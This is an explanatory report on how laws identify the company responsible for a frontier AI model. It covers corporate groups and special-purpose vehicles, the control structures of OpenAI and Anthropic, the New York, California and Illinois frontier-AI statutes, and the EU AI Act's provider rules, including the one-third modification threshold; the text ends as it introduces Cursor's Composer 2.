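# Which company answers for a frontier AI model: special-purpose vehicles, cloud regions and vendor chains

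## The companies behind a frontier model and the meanings of control

A frontier AI model is at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Training one takes a very large number of specialised chips, and running it for the public takes more. One company seldom does all the work. The firm whose name is on the product may rent its chips from a second firm, keep the finished model in a third and reach most of its customers through a fourth. These firms are often in different countries.

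Before a law can make a company publish a safety policy, report an accident, answer a regulator's letters or pay a fine, a regulator or court has to settle which of the companies behind a model the law means. The companies need to know this too, preferably before the regulator or court decides. The problem is much older than AI. Bank supervisors, accountants, export-control officials and privacy regulators have all had to pick one company out of a group, and they have not all used the same method.

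### Entities, groups and owners

A legal entity is a person or organisation that can own property, sign contracts, be sued and owe fines in its own name. Human beings and companies are legal entities, but a corporate group usually isn't. "Google", as most people use the word, covers many companies, so a contract or court judgment has to name one or more of them.

A company's owners normally have limited liability, which means that if the company can't pay its debts, they can lose only what they invested. This holds even for a parent company that owns every share of a subsidiary. If a regulator fines a subsidiary $10 million and the subsidiary has only $2 million, the regulator can collect at most $2 million from it. To collect the rest from the parent, the regulator needs a statute that makes the parent liable, a guarantee that the parent signed, or a court willing to disregard the legal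 separation between the two companies. Courts rarely do this, and mostly when the owners have abused that separation.

An affiliate of a company is any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controller. Control means the power to decide what a company (or, in this report, a model) does, but each law has its own test for that power. One may require more than half of the votes, another the right to appoint the board. Two companies can therefore be affiliates under one law but not under another. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or profits from a company, whether directly or through others. If a woman owns a holding company that owns a second holding company that owns a data centre, she is the data centre's beneficial owner, even though its list of shareholders shows only the second holding company. Governments collect such names mostly to catch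 money launderers and tax evaders, but New York now asks for owners' names from large AI developers as well.

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company that another company, the sponsor, sets up for one narrow task, such as owning a data centre. The sponsor does this to keep the SPV's assets and debts separate from its own. Meta and xAI have both financed data centres this way.

Companies often use such structures for reasons other than avoiding responsibility. Lenders often prefer an SPV because they can lend against the chips and the rent the chips earn without having to judge the sponsor's whole business, and because they don't have to share the chips with the sponsor's other creditors if the sponsor can't pay its debts. An SPV also lets an outside investor buy into one building without buying into the company that uses it. Many of the other subsidiaries exist for tax reasons, since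 the country where a company holds its software affects where it pays tax on the income. Others exist because hiring staff, buying land or getting a licence abroad is often simpler through a local company, and sometimes impossible without one. But a subsidiary limits liability just as well whatever the reason for creating it, so an innocent motive doesn't help a creditor with an unpaid claim.

### The jobs, and an invented group that divides them

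Seven jobs matter for working out who answers for a model, and a different company can do each:

- Ordering the training run, which means deciding what to train, on what data and with how much computing, and finding the money.
- Owning the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ownership here is a matter of legal title, like owning a patent.
- Holding a copy of the weights. Whoever holds a usable copy can run the model, with or without title to it.
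- Owning the chips.
- Running the model for customers, so that a question goes in and an answer comes out.
- Selling access, under the developer's brand or another one.
- Receiving the revenue.

A developer can use far more chips than it owns. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had $895.4 billion of compute commitments. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue.

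Alder Inc., an invented American company with revenue of $4 billion a year, illustrates the division. It owns all of Alder Training, an American subsidiary that employs the engineers. Alder Training has no revenue, so Alder pays its bills. Alder's board decides which models to build, and Alder Training builds them. When a model is finished, Alder Training transfers the title to Alder Ireland, a Dublin subsidiary with a handful of staff, which licenses the model back to Alder. The training takes place in Norway, on chips that belong to an SPV called Alder Compute. An outside investment fund owns 80% of Alder Compute, and Alder owns 20%. An unrelated cloud company holds a copy of the weights and runs the model from its German cloud region. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where a cloud company's customers can store data and run software. An unrelated reseller buys access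 and sells it to small businesses, which may never have heard of Alder. The suppliers, hosts and resellers between a model's developer and its final user form the vendor chain.

If the model causes serious harm, a regulator has at least five reasonable ways to try to work out who is responsible.

| Test | Answer for Alder's model | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it? | Alder Ireland, which has title to the weights | A transfer of the title to another subsidiary |
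| Who decides? | Alder Inc., whose board approves the training and the release | Proof that someone else made the decision at issue |
| Who performs the activity? | Alder Training for the training; the cloud company for running the model | The activity that the law happens to name |
| Where does it happen? | Norway for the training, which points to Alder Compute; Germany for the running, which points to the cloud company | A move to another data centre |
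| Who bears the financial risk? | For the chips, mainly the outside fund | A guarantee from Alder against the fund's losses |

Each of these answers has some merit. Ownership is the easiest to check, because it is recorded in contracts and registers, but in this case it leads to a small office in Dublin where nobody can say how the model works. Asking who decides leads to the company that could have acted differently, which seems closest to what people mean by responsibility. But who decides is also the hardest to prove from outside, because the evidence is in board minutes and emails, and because the cloud company and the reseller make some of the decisions.

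Looking for the company that does the work is practical because that company has the engineers and the records. But Alder Training has no money, and it follows instructions. A law that covered only companies that both train a frontier model and have large revenue would miss every company in this group if it were applied to one company at a time. Going by location gives a regulator a company its own courts can reach, but Alder Compute is within reach because it owns machines in Norway, and it may not know what ran on them. The fund knows even less. Financial risk is still a serious test in accounting, where the aim is to find out who will bear the losses, and the detailed terms matter a lot. If Alder has promised to cover any fall in the value of the chips, the fund's 80% is a poor guide to who would lose the money.

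Whether Alder Compute is Alder's affiliate also depends on what control means. It is not an affiliate if control means owning a majority of the shares, but it may well be if control means the power to decide what the SPV does. Alder could hold that power under a lease or a management contract with only 20% of the shares, or with none.

### OpenAI: a minority stake and the whole board

The same gap between owning and deciding exists at the top of real developers' corporate groups. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group PBC. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when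 the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%.

Microsoft holds slightly more shares than the Foundation, but nobody has a majority. Only the Foundation has special voting rights, which let it appoint every member of OpenAI Group's board and replace directors at any time. If control meant holding a majority of shares, no one would control OpenAI Group. If it meant holding more than 25%, both Microsoft and the Foundation would, and if it meant the power to appoint the board, only the Foundation would. New share sales could shrink the Foundation's 26% stake, but nothing in OpenAI's description ties its power over the board to the size of that stake.

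The Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's shares at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. Those rights include a warrant, a contract that gives the Foundation significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

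It is harder to tell how independently the Foundation uses its power. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its assessment of the restructuring, found that the Foundation can halt the release of a model, which is a direct form of control. It also found that the Foundation has the sole right to hire OpenAI Group's directors but not the sole right to fire them. OpenAI's own summary omits this qualification. Of the eight Foundation directors whom OpenAI listed, seven, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so any decision to overrule that board would fall mostly to its own members. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee and attends the other board without a vote. A second director was to move to the same arrangement within a year.

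A prospectus would help settle such points, because a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe who controls it in a registration statement called Form S-1. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted one in June 2026, but confidentially.

### Anthropic: two controllers with no shares in the profit

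Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, closed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026, with an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares the public bought are one of five classes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the closing, describes them as follows.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
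| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not choose |
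| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named Amazon and Google among the Class N holders, who have money in the company but almost no formal say. The seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for about 5%. They would keep their 50.1% of the votes even if they gave nearly all of those shares away. The single Class F share disappears only after the number of co-founders in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

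The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. Four were in office in October 2026, including the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company's outside lawyers wrote that the trustees would gain the power to elect more of the directors in stages. According to Anthropic, the trust used its power in April 2026 to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

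*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warned against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's majority of the board, or comparing their size, because the two powers apply to different votes. Together, the trust and the founders' company can choose every director, but that does not mean either one runs Claude. Under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, which belong to the executives and the board. The two most senior executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also co-founders and directors.

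Under Nasdaq's own test, Anthropic is a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. That status exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq therefore treats a trust with no economic stake as the controller, although Amodei, who benefits from the exemption, belongs to the other controlling group.

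It is less certain whether the trust would prevail in an open conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Outsiders could not check this before the listing, because the agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter in early October for *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The charter did entitle the trust to advance notice of certain steps, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so that its directors could try to stop them.

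At that time, though, the trust did not have its majority. It could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For at least four months, anyone relying on the charter would have concluded that the trust controlled the board, although its appointees held only half of the filled seats.

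## California, New York and Illinois: counting affiliates and registering owners

Three American states have passed laws specifically for frontier AI developers, starting with California's SB 53. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois then passed SB 315. The Illinois law and New York's amended one both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

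### Who counts as a developer

Most of the definitions in the three laws are nearly identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training or other material modification by the developer.

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) define a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Because intention is enough, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough run, possibly months before it has a model to release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the wording "trains, or initiates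 the training of" and doesn't mention intention, so a developer in Illinois could argue that it has no frontier model until the run passes 10^26 operations.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to large frontier developers. All three laws define a company's affiliate in the usual way, as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it, even through a chain of other companies. None of their lists of definitions includes control.

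New York and Illinois define "person" broadly. Their definitions include companies, partnerships, joint ventures and any other "group of persons acting in concert". California's list of definitions has no entry for the word.

In the invented Alder group, Alder Training carried out the training run, so it is a frontier developer in all three states. It has no revenue of its own, but its owner, Alder Inc., controls it under any test of control. Alder Inc.'s $4 billion in revenue therefore counts toward Alder Training's total, which makes Alder Training a large frontier developer.

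Alder Inc. is probably a frontier developer too. Its board ordered the training run and the company paid for it, which in ordinary English is initiating it. But the laws don't define "initiated", and a lawyer for Alder could argue that only the company whose engineers started the run initiated it. The definitions don't limit a model to one developer. The rest of the group and its partners fall outside the definitions. Alder Ireland owns the weights, and the others own the chips, run the model or sell access to it, none of which is training.

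The revenue test also misses some companies that weren't structured to avoid it. A new laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing has no revenue. Unless an investor with large revenue controls it, the laboratory can train a model as big as any of its competitors' and still not be a large frontier developer.

### A joint venture, a contractor and a sale

Suppose Alder and an equally rich rival set up a joint venture, each owning half, to train the model, and the venture has no revenue of its own. If control means a majority of the votes, neither parent controls the joint venture, and it is a frontier developer but not a large one. If control includes the power to block any decision, both parents control it and it is a large frontier developer. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could also argue that the parents and the joint venture acted in concert and are therefore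 a single person with their combined revenue. I expect that argument would succeed against two companies that planned a training run together, but no court has considered it.

The joint venture's size also affects enforcement in Illinois. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the act's section on fines covers only large frontier developers. A joint venture that was not a large frontier developer would still have to report, but would face no fine under that section if it failed to.

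Suppose Alder instead hires an unrelated company with $50 million in revenue to train a model from start to finish. The contractor is a frontier developer because it did the training, but its revenue is too low to make it a large one. Alder's revenue doesn't count towards the contractor's total, since a customer is not an affiliate. The heavier duties therefore apply to Alder if ordering and paying for the training counts as having "initiated" it, and to nobody on the narrow reading of that word.

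The laws deal least well with the sale of a model. A company that "has trained" a frontier model remains its developer after selling the weights, and a buyer that only runs the model never becomes one, even if it serves millions of customers. An earlier version of New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, provided that if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the buyer became the large developer and took over the duties. The current definitions have no such clause.

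A buyer that trains the model further is harder to classify. The 10^26 count includes the original run, so the modified model is a frontier model however little computing power the buyer adds. But in California and New York a developer must also have used that much computing power itself, or intend to, and it is unclear whether the buyer counts as having used the seller's. An amendment to the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, required a person to meet the definition for a "modified or derivative version" of a frontier model, but the enacted definition leaves this wording out.

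### If the developer cannot pay

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has the same limits. The affiliate clause affects only the size test, so Alder's revenue makes Alder Training large without making Alder liable for Alder Training's fines. The duties, such as the one in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) to publish a safety framework, belong to the large frontier developer.

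If Alder Training had no money, the state would do best to show that Alder Inc. was itself a developer because it initiated the training. Otherwise it could ask a court to disregard the two companies' legal separation, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The RAISE Act doesn't mention veil piercing, but it doesn't limit remedies under existing law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026), which presumably include veil piercing. Illinois has a similar clause.

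New York courts generally require proof that the owner completely dominated the company and used that control to commit a fraud or other wrong. HGAR's *LLCs and Corporations*, a column from a New York estate agents' association, lists some signs of domination that courts look for: ignoring corporate formalities, giving the company too little capital, mixing its money with the owner's, and overlapping ownership. Alder Training has little capital and a single owner. But a parent that pays its subsidiary's bills under a proper contract and keeps separate accounts has not mixed their money. The state would also have to show a wrong beyond the unpaid fine, for instance that Alder emptied the subsidiary's account once it knew a penalty was coming.

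In practice Alder would almost certainly pay, because a $1 million fine is 0.025% of its annual revenue and the company needs Alder Training to build its next model. A subsidiary with no assets is a much bigger problem for people injured by a model, because their claims under ordinary liability law could total billions of dollars.

### New York's register

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give:

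- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- the holders of 5% or more of a private developer, and those who held 5% or more at any time in the past five years;
- for a listed company, only the holders of 50% or more;
- three people whom the authorities can contact.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if its contents change materially or "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Illinois's register is nearly identical but requires annual renewal.

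Asking for every trading name is useful, because customers and accident victims usually know a product by its brand. The list of owners is a less reliable guide to who controls a developer. While OpenAI remains private, it will have to name the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, but the section doesn't require it to explain that only the Foundation can appoint the board. The section also doesn't require a developer to list its affiliates, the owner of its chips or the companies that hold copies of its weights. The office that runs the register decides what the form contains, so it can ask for more.

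Section 1428 also requires the developer to file, but its passage on shareholders refers to "such owner" without having introduced an owner. Read literally, the section requires a private developer to list its own current shareholders and the owner's former ones. For Alder, that means the current shareholders of Alder Training and the former shareholders of Alder Ireland. This is probably a drafting mistake, and it does little harm within one group, because the same people ultimately own both companies. It would matter if an unrelated company had bought the model, because the seller would have to renew its statement but the list of required information doesn't include the buyer's name. Illinois enacted the same passage, including the word "owner".

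A developer that lists on a stock market has to name far fewer owners in New York's register. Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November 2026, ten days after New York began accepting registrations. If it had stayed private, it would have had to name every past and present holder of 5% or more. It now has to name only holders of at least 50%, and it may not have any. Section 1428 does not specify whether an "interest" means voting rights or a financial stake. If it means a financial stake, the register will omit both of Anthropic's controllers, the founders' company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic names both in its S-1 because securities law requires it.

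The 5% rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the 50% rule applies if the owner or the parent is listed. A private subsidiary of a listed parent therefore seems to fall under both, as Alder Training would if Alder listed its shares.

The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1,000 about every half second. The law is also unclear about who owes the penalty. The ban applies to large frontier developers, but the penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", which the law never defines. That could include the cloud company that runs Alder's model. The better reading is probably narrower, because the daily penalty is for failing to file a statement "as required by this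 section", and only the developer has to file one.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is not clear from the section whether the office will also publish the names of their owners.

Registration in New York has only just begun. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September 2026 the first full-time appointment at DIGIT, the new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes reported that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and that the unit was still hiring. No registered developer seems to have been publicly named by early December.

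### Regulating companies instead of models

These state laws apply to a company because it trained a model of a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that laws should instead apply based on the company's characteristics, particularly how much it spends on AI.

They argue in part that training compute is a poor measure of danger. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Soon after its veto in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to work on a question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training compute almost certainly fell below the threshold. Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another,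 or restart a failed run from a saved copy. Each law has to settle whether that computing counts, and states could decide differently.

The other part concerns risks that don't come from any one model. A company may fail to protect an algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may also have two models that are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They contrasted both with drug makers, whose pills don't change after they leave the factory. For this reason, American law regulates many financial firms at the level of the whole company but regulates drugs product by product.

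Their sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That would include the rich laboratory with no sales, which the states' revenue test misses. They also accepted, as a possible intermediate step, a law that uses a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulates those companies' wider conduct. The state laws are close to that. Illinois, for example, requires a company's safety framework to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights.

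A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. If Alder spent $1.8 billion through two subsidiaries, $900 million each, neither would reach $1 billion, and the sample wording has no clause that adds affiliates' spending together. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the law already has ways to deal with this, including veil piercing, substantive consolidation (pooling the assets and debts of several companies in one bankruptcy), the integrated enterprise test in labour law and the control tests in banking. They added that so few companies are at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be easy to spot.

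Two of these four tools, veil piercing and consolidation, don't fit the problem. They determine who pays a company's debts, not whether spending should be added up to decide if a law covered the company. Courts are also reluctant to use them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the defendant had allegedly divided a taxi fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and New York's highest court still found the complaint insufficient to make him personally liable. In *Owens Corning* (2005), which they also cite, a federal appeals court overturned an order for consolidation.

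The integrated enterprise test is much closer to what they need. In the 1965 Supreme Court case they cite for it, the Court combined the receipts of several radio stations to decide whether the business was large enough for the federal labour board to have jurisdiction. It looked at whether the stations had common owners and managers, connected operations and central control of labour relations. But the board developed that test under its own statute, and a new AI regulator would have to persuade a court that it could do the same.

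The banking tests work because Congress wrote them into law. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence. Under that definition, both parents of the 50/50 joint venture would control it, and their revenue would count. The state AI laws use the word "control" but include none of these tests.

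The reply therefore holds only to the extent that legislators or regulators put the tools into the law. New York has gone furthest. It counts affiliates' revenue and treats people acting in concert as one person. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. The department already supervises banks and could probably adopt a definition of control much like the banking one. California's affiliate clause adds up revenue but not computing power. If one Alder subsidiary did the first 60% of a training run and another did the rest, each might argue that it had not itself used 10^26 operations. California could answer that the second subsidiary inherits the first one's count, or that Alder Inc. initiated the whole run, but it lacks New York's express wording on groups.

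The stronger part of the reply is probably that there are few frontier companies, since a regulator can watch ten companies closely. But obvious evasion can still be lawful. And if a joint venture or contractor exists for ordinary business reasons, a test for bad faith won't catch the arrangement, even though it leaves the same gap in the law's coverage.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worried more about another objection, that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and so to companies too small or too numerous for such a law. They admitted they had no very good answer, but thought the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

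### Registering models and checking on buyers

Hadfield (2026) made a case for registration that depends less on finding the right company in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the United States had no register specific to AI, and New York's final text was still a month away. Hadfield proposed registering models, an idea first put forward with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. A developer would have to tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard. The proposal was meant to let officials see what companies were building before deciding what to regulate.

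The proposal differs most from New York's in placing a duty on buyers. A company that bought a model or access to one would face a penalty if it didn't check the model's registration, much as employers have to check that a new employee is allowed to work and banks have to check that a business customer is registered. In the Alder example, the reseller would refuse to sell an unregistered model to avoid a fine, so some company in the group would have to register it, whichever one a court might later call the developer. Foreign developers would have the same incentive to register. The government could also quickly stop sales of a model that turned out to be dangerous by suspending its registration.

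New York's register can't do this, since it records companies and their owners but puts no duty on customers. Hadfield's doesn't record who owns the developer, so it would be little help to an official trying to find out who could order a model's withdrawal or pay for the damage. It also relies on a buyer. Hadfield left open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it uses only internally, whereas New York and Illinois forbid large developers even to develop a model without registering.

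## The EU AI Act: who is the provider of a model that passes between firms

The American laws apply to the company that trained a model. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its duties on the "provider", which may be a different company from the one that trained the model. Under Article 3, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges for the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

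The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the definitions. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

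A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, don't count. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties don't depend on revenue, so the laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales, which isn't a large frontier developer in the United States, would have all of them in the EU once it released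 its model there.

Training a model doesn't by itself make a company a provider. But under the guidelines, a company should estimate the computing a model will need before the main training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10^25 operations. A company can place a model on the market without selling it, by using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

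### Commissioned, shared and excluded models

| Arrangement | Provider, according to the guidelines | Frontier developer under the American state laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company hires a contractor to train a model, then releases it | The company | The contractor, and the company too if ordering the training "initiated" it |
| A developer uploads its model to another company's online repository | The developer | The developer |
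| A consortium has several organisations develop a model for it, then releases it | Usually the coordinator, otherwise the consortium | Whoever trained it or initiated the training |
| A developer bars its model from the EU, but a customer builds it into a product sold there | The customer | The developer |
| A company modifies another's model, using more than a third of the original training compute | That company, for the modified model | The original developer, and perhaps the company too |

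Under the European definition, Alder is the provider if it hires the contractor that had only $50 million in revenue and releases the model as its own. This result does not depend on what "initiated" means.

The provider is harder to identify within Alder, because the guidelines don't mention corporate groups. Alder Inc. is the natural provider of a model that its board ordered and that carries its brand. But Alder Ireland already owns the weights. If it also acquired the trademark, commissioned the next model from Alder Training and signed the contracts with European customers, it would fit the definition, even though the board in America still made every decision. The Commission could answer that Alder Inc. had the model developed, but Alder would have a respectable argument based on the definition's wording.

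The choice could affect the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Alder Inc.'s revenue is $120 million. If only Alder Ireland's turnover counted, and it was small, the maximum would be €15 million. The guidelines don't specify whose turnover counts. The same question arises under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also fines a "provider".

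A reseller doesn't become the provider of Alder's model just by putting its own brand on it, because the reseller neither developed the model nor had it developed, and Alder had already made the model available. The reseller may instead be the provider of an AI system, meaning a product built around a model, and the Act sets separate duties for providers of AI systems. The cloud company that runs the model for Alder isn't the model's provider either, although its hosting contract may give it other responsibilities.

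If a consortium's coordinator is treated as the provider, it could be a university department with no money to pay a fine. The consortium itself could be treated as the provider instead, since the definition includes any "other body". But a consortium that isn't a legal entity has no bank account of its own, so the regulator would still need a way to collect a fine from its members. The guidelines leave this to be settled case by case. A joint venture company that released a model under its own name would be simpler, since it would be the provider whether or not either parent controlled it.

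Under the rule on excluded models, if a developer supplies its model outside the EU to a customer whose product later reaches Europeans, the developer is still the provider. The customer becomes the provider only if the developer has ruled out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way".

This rule ensures that every model in use in the EU has a provider, but the provider may be a customer that can't meet the obligations. For example, it may not know what data the developer used. The guidelines let a company that modifies a model document only its own changes, but they set no such limit for a customer that changed nothing. Read literally, they would require that customer to document the whole model. A careful customer would refuse the licence or insist on a contract that gives it the information, so the rule will mostly affect customers that didn't read the licence.

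After an outright sale, the buyer can become the model's provider under the EU AI Act, whereas the American laws never make a buyer that only runs a model its developer. If Alder sold its weights to a European company before any release, the sale would place the model on the market and Alder would be the provider. But if Alder sold them in America and barred their use in the EU, a buyer that put the model into a European product anyway would become the provider.

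### The one-third rule

A company can turn someone else's model into a new one by modifying it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) pointed out that the Act does not settle which changes are large enough or who is then responsible. Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

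Suppose Alder's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. If another company uses 6 × 10^24 operations to modify it, 20% of the original amount, Alder remains the only provider. If that company instead uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 40%, it becomes the provider of the modified model, while Alder remains the provider of the original.

The Commission chose a ratio because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A modifier usually doesn't change P, so the ratio of its compute to the original developer's is about the same as the ratio of their training data. A modifier therefore meets the threshold, roughly, if it trained the model on at least a third as much data as the original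 developer did.

A small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards and increase the danger far more than a large amount of training on, say, legal documents. The Commission could still treat the company that did this training as a provider, because the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator and the underlying test includes systemic risk. The company would probably point to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, which says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third.

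The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a chain of modifiers. If one company adds 30% to Alder's model and passes it to a second, which adds the same amount, each is below the threshold, although together they have added 60%.

Alder itself could add any amount of training without creating a new model. Earlier working documents applied the one-third threshold to the original provider too, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), but the final guidelines treat everything the original provider later does to a model as part of the same model's life. It therefore matters who modified the model, which isn't always obvious. For example, a customer may choose the data for extra training on the developer's machines but never receive the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights, which is separate from corporate control through shares or board seats,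 may be an important factor in such cases.

Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a legal threshold:

- If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

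For Alder's model, the true limit is 10^25, but a modifier that didn't know the original compute would face a limit a third as high. Not knowing the original compute usually makes the test stricter, so modifiers have a good reason to ask for it.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the American start-up Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was a modified version of Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for free download.

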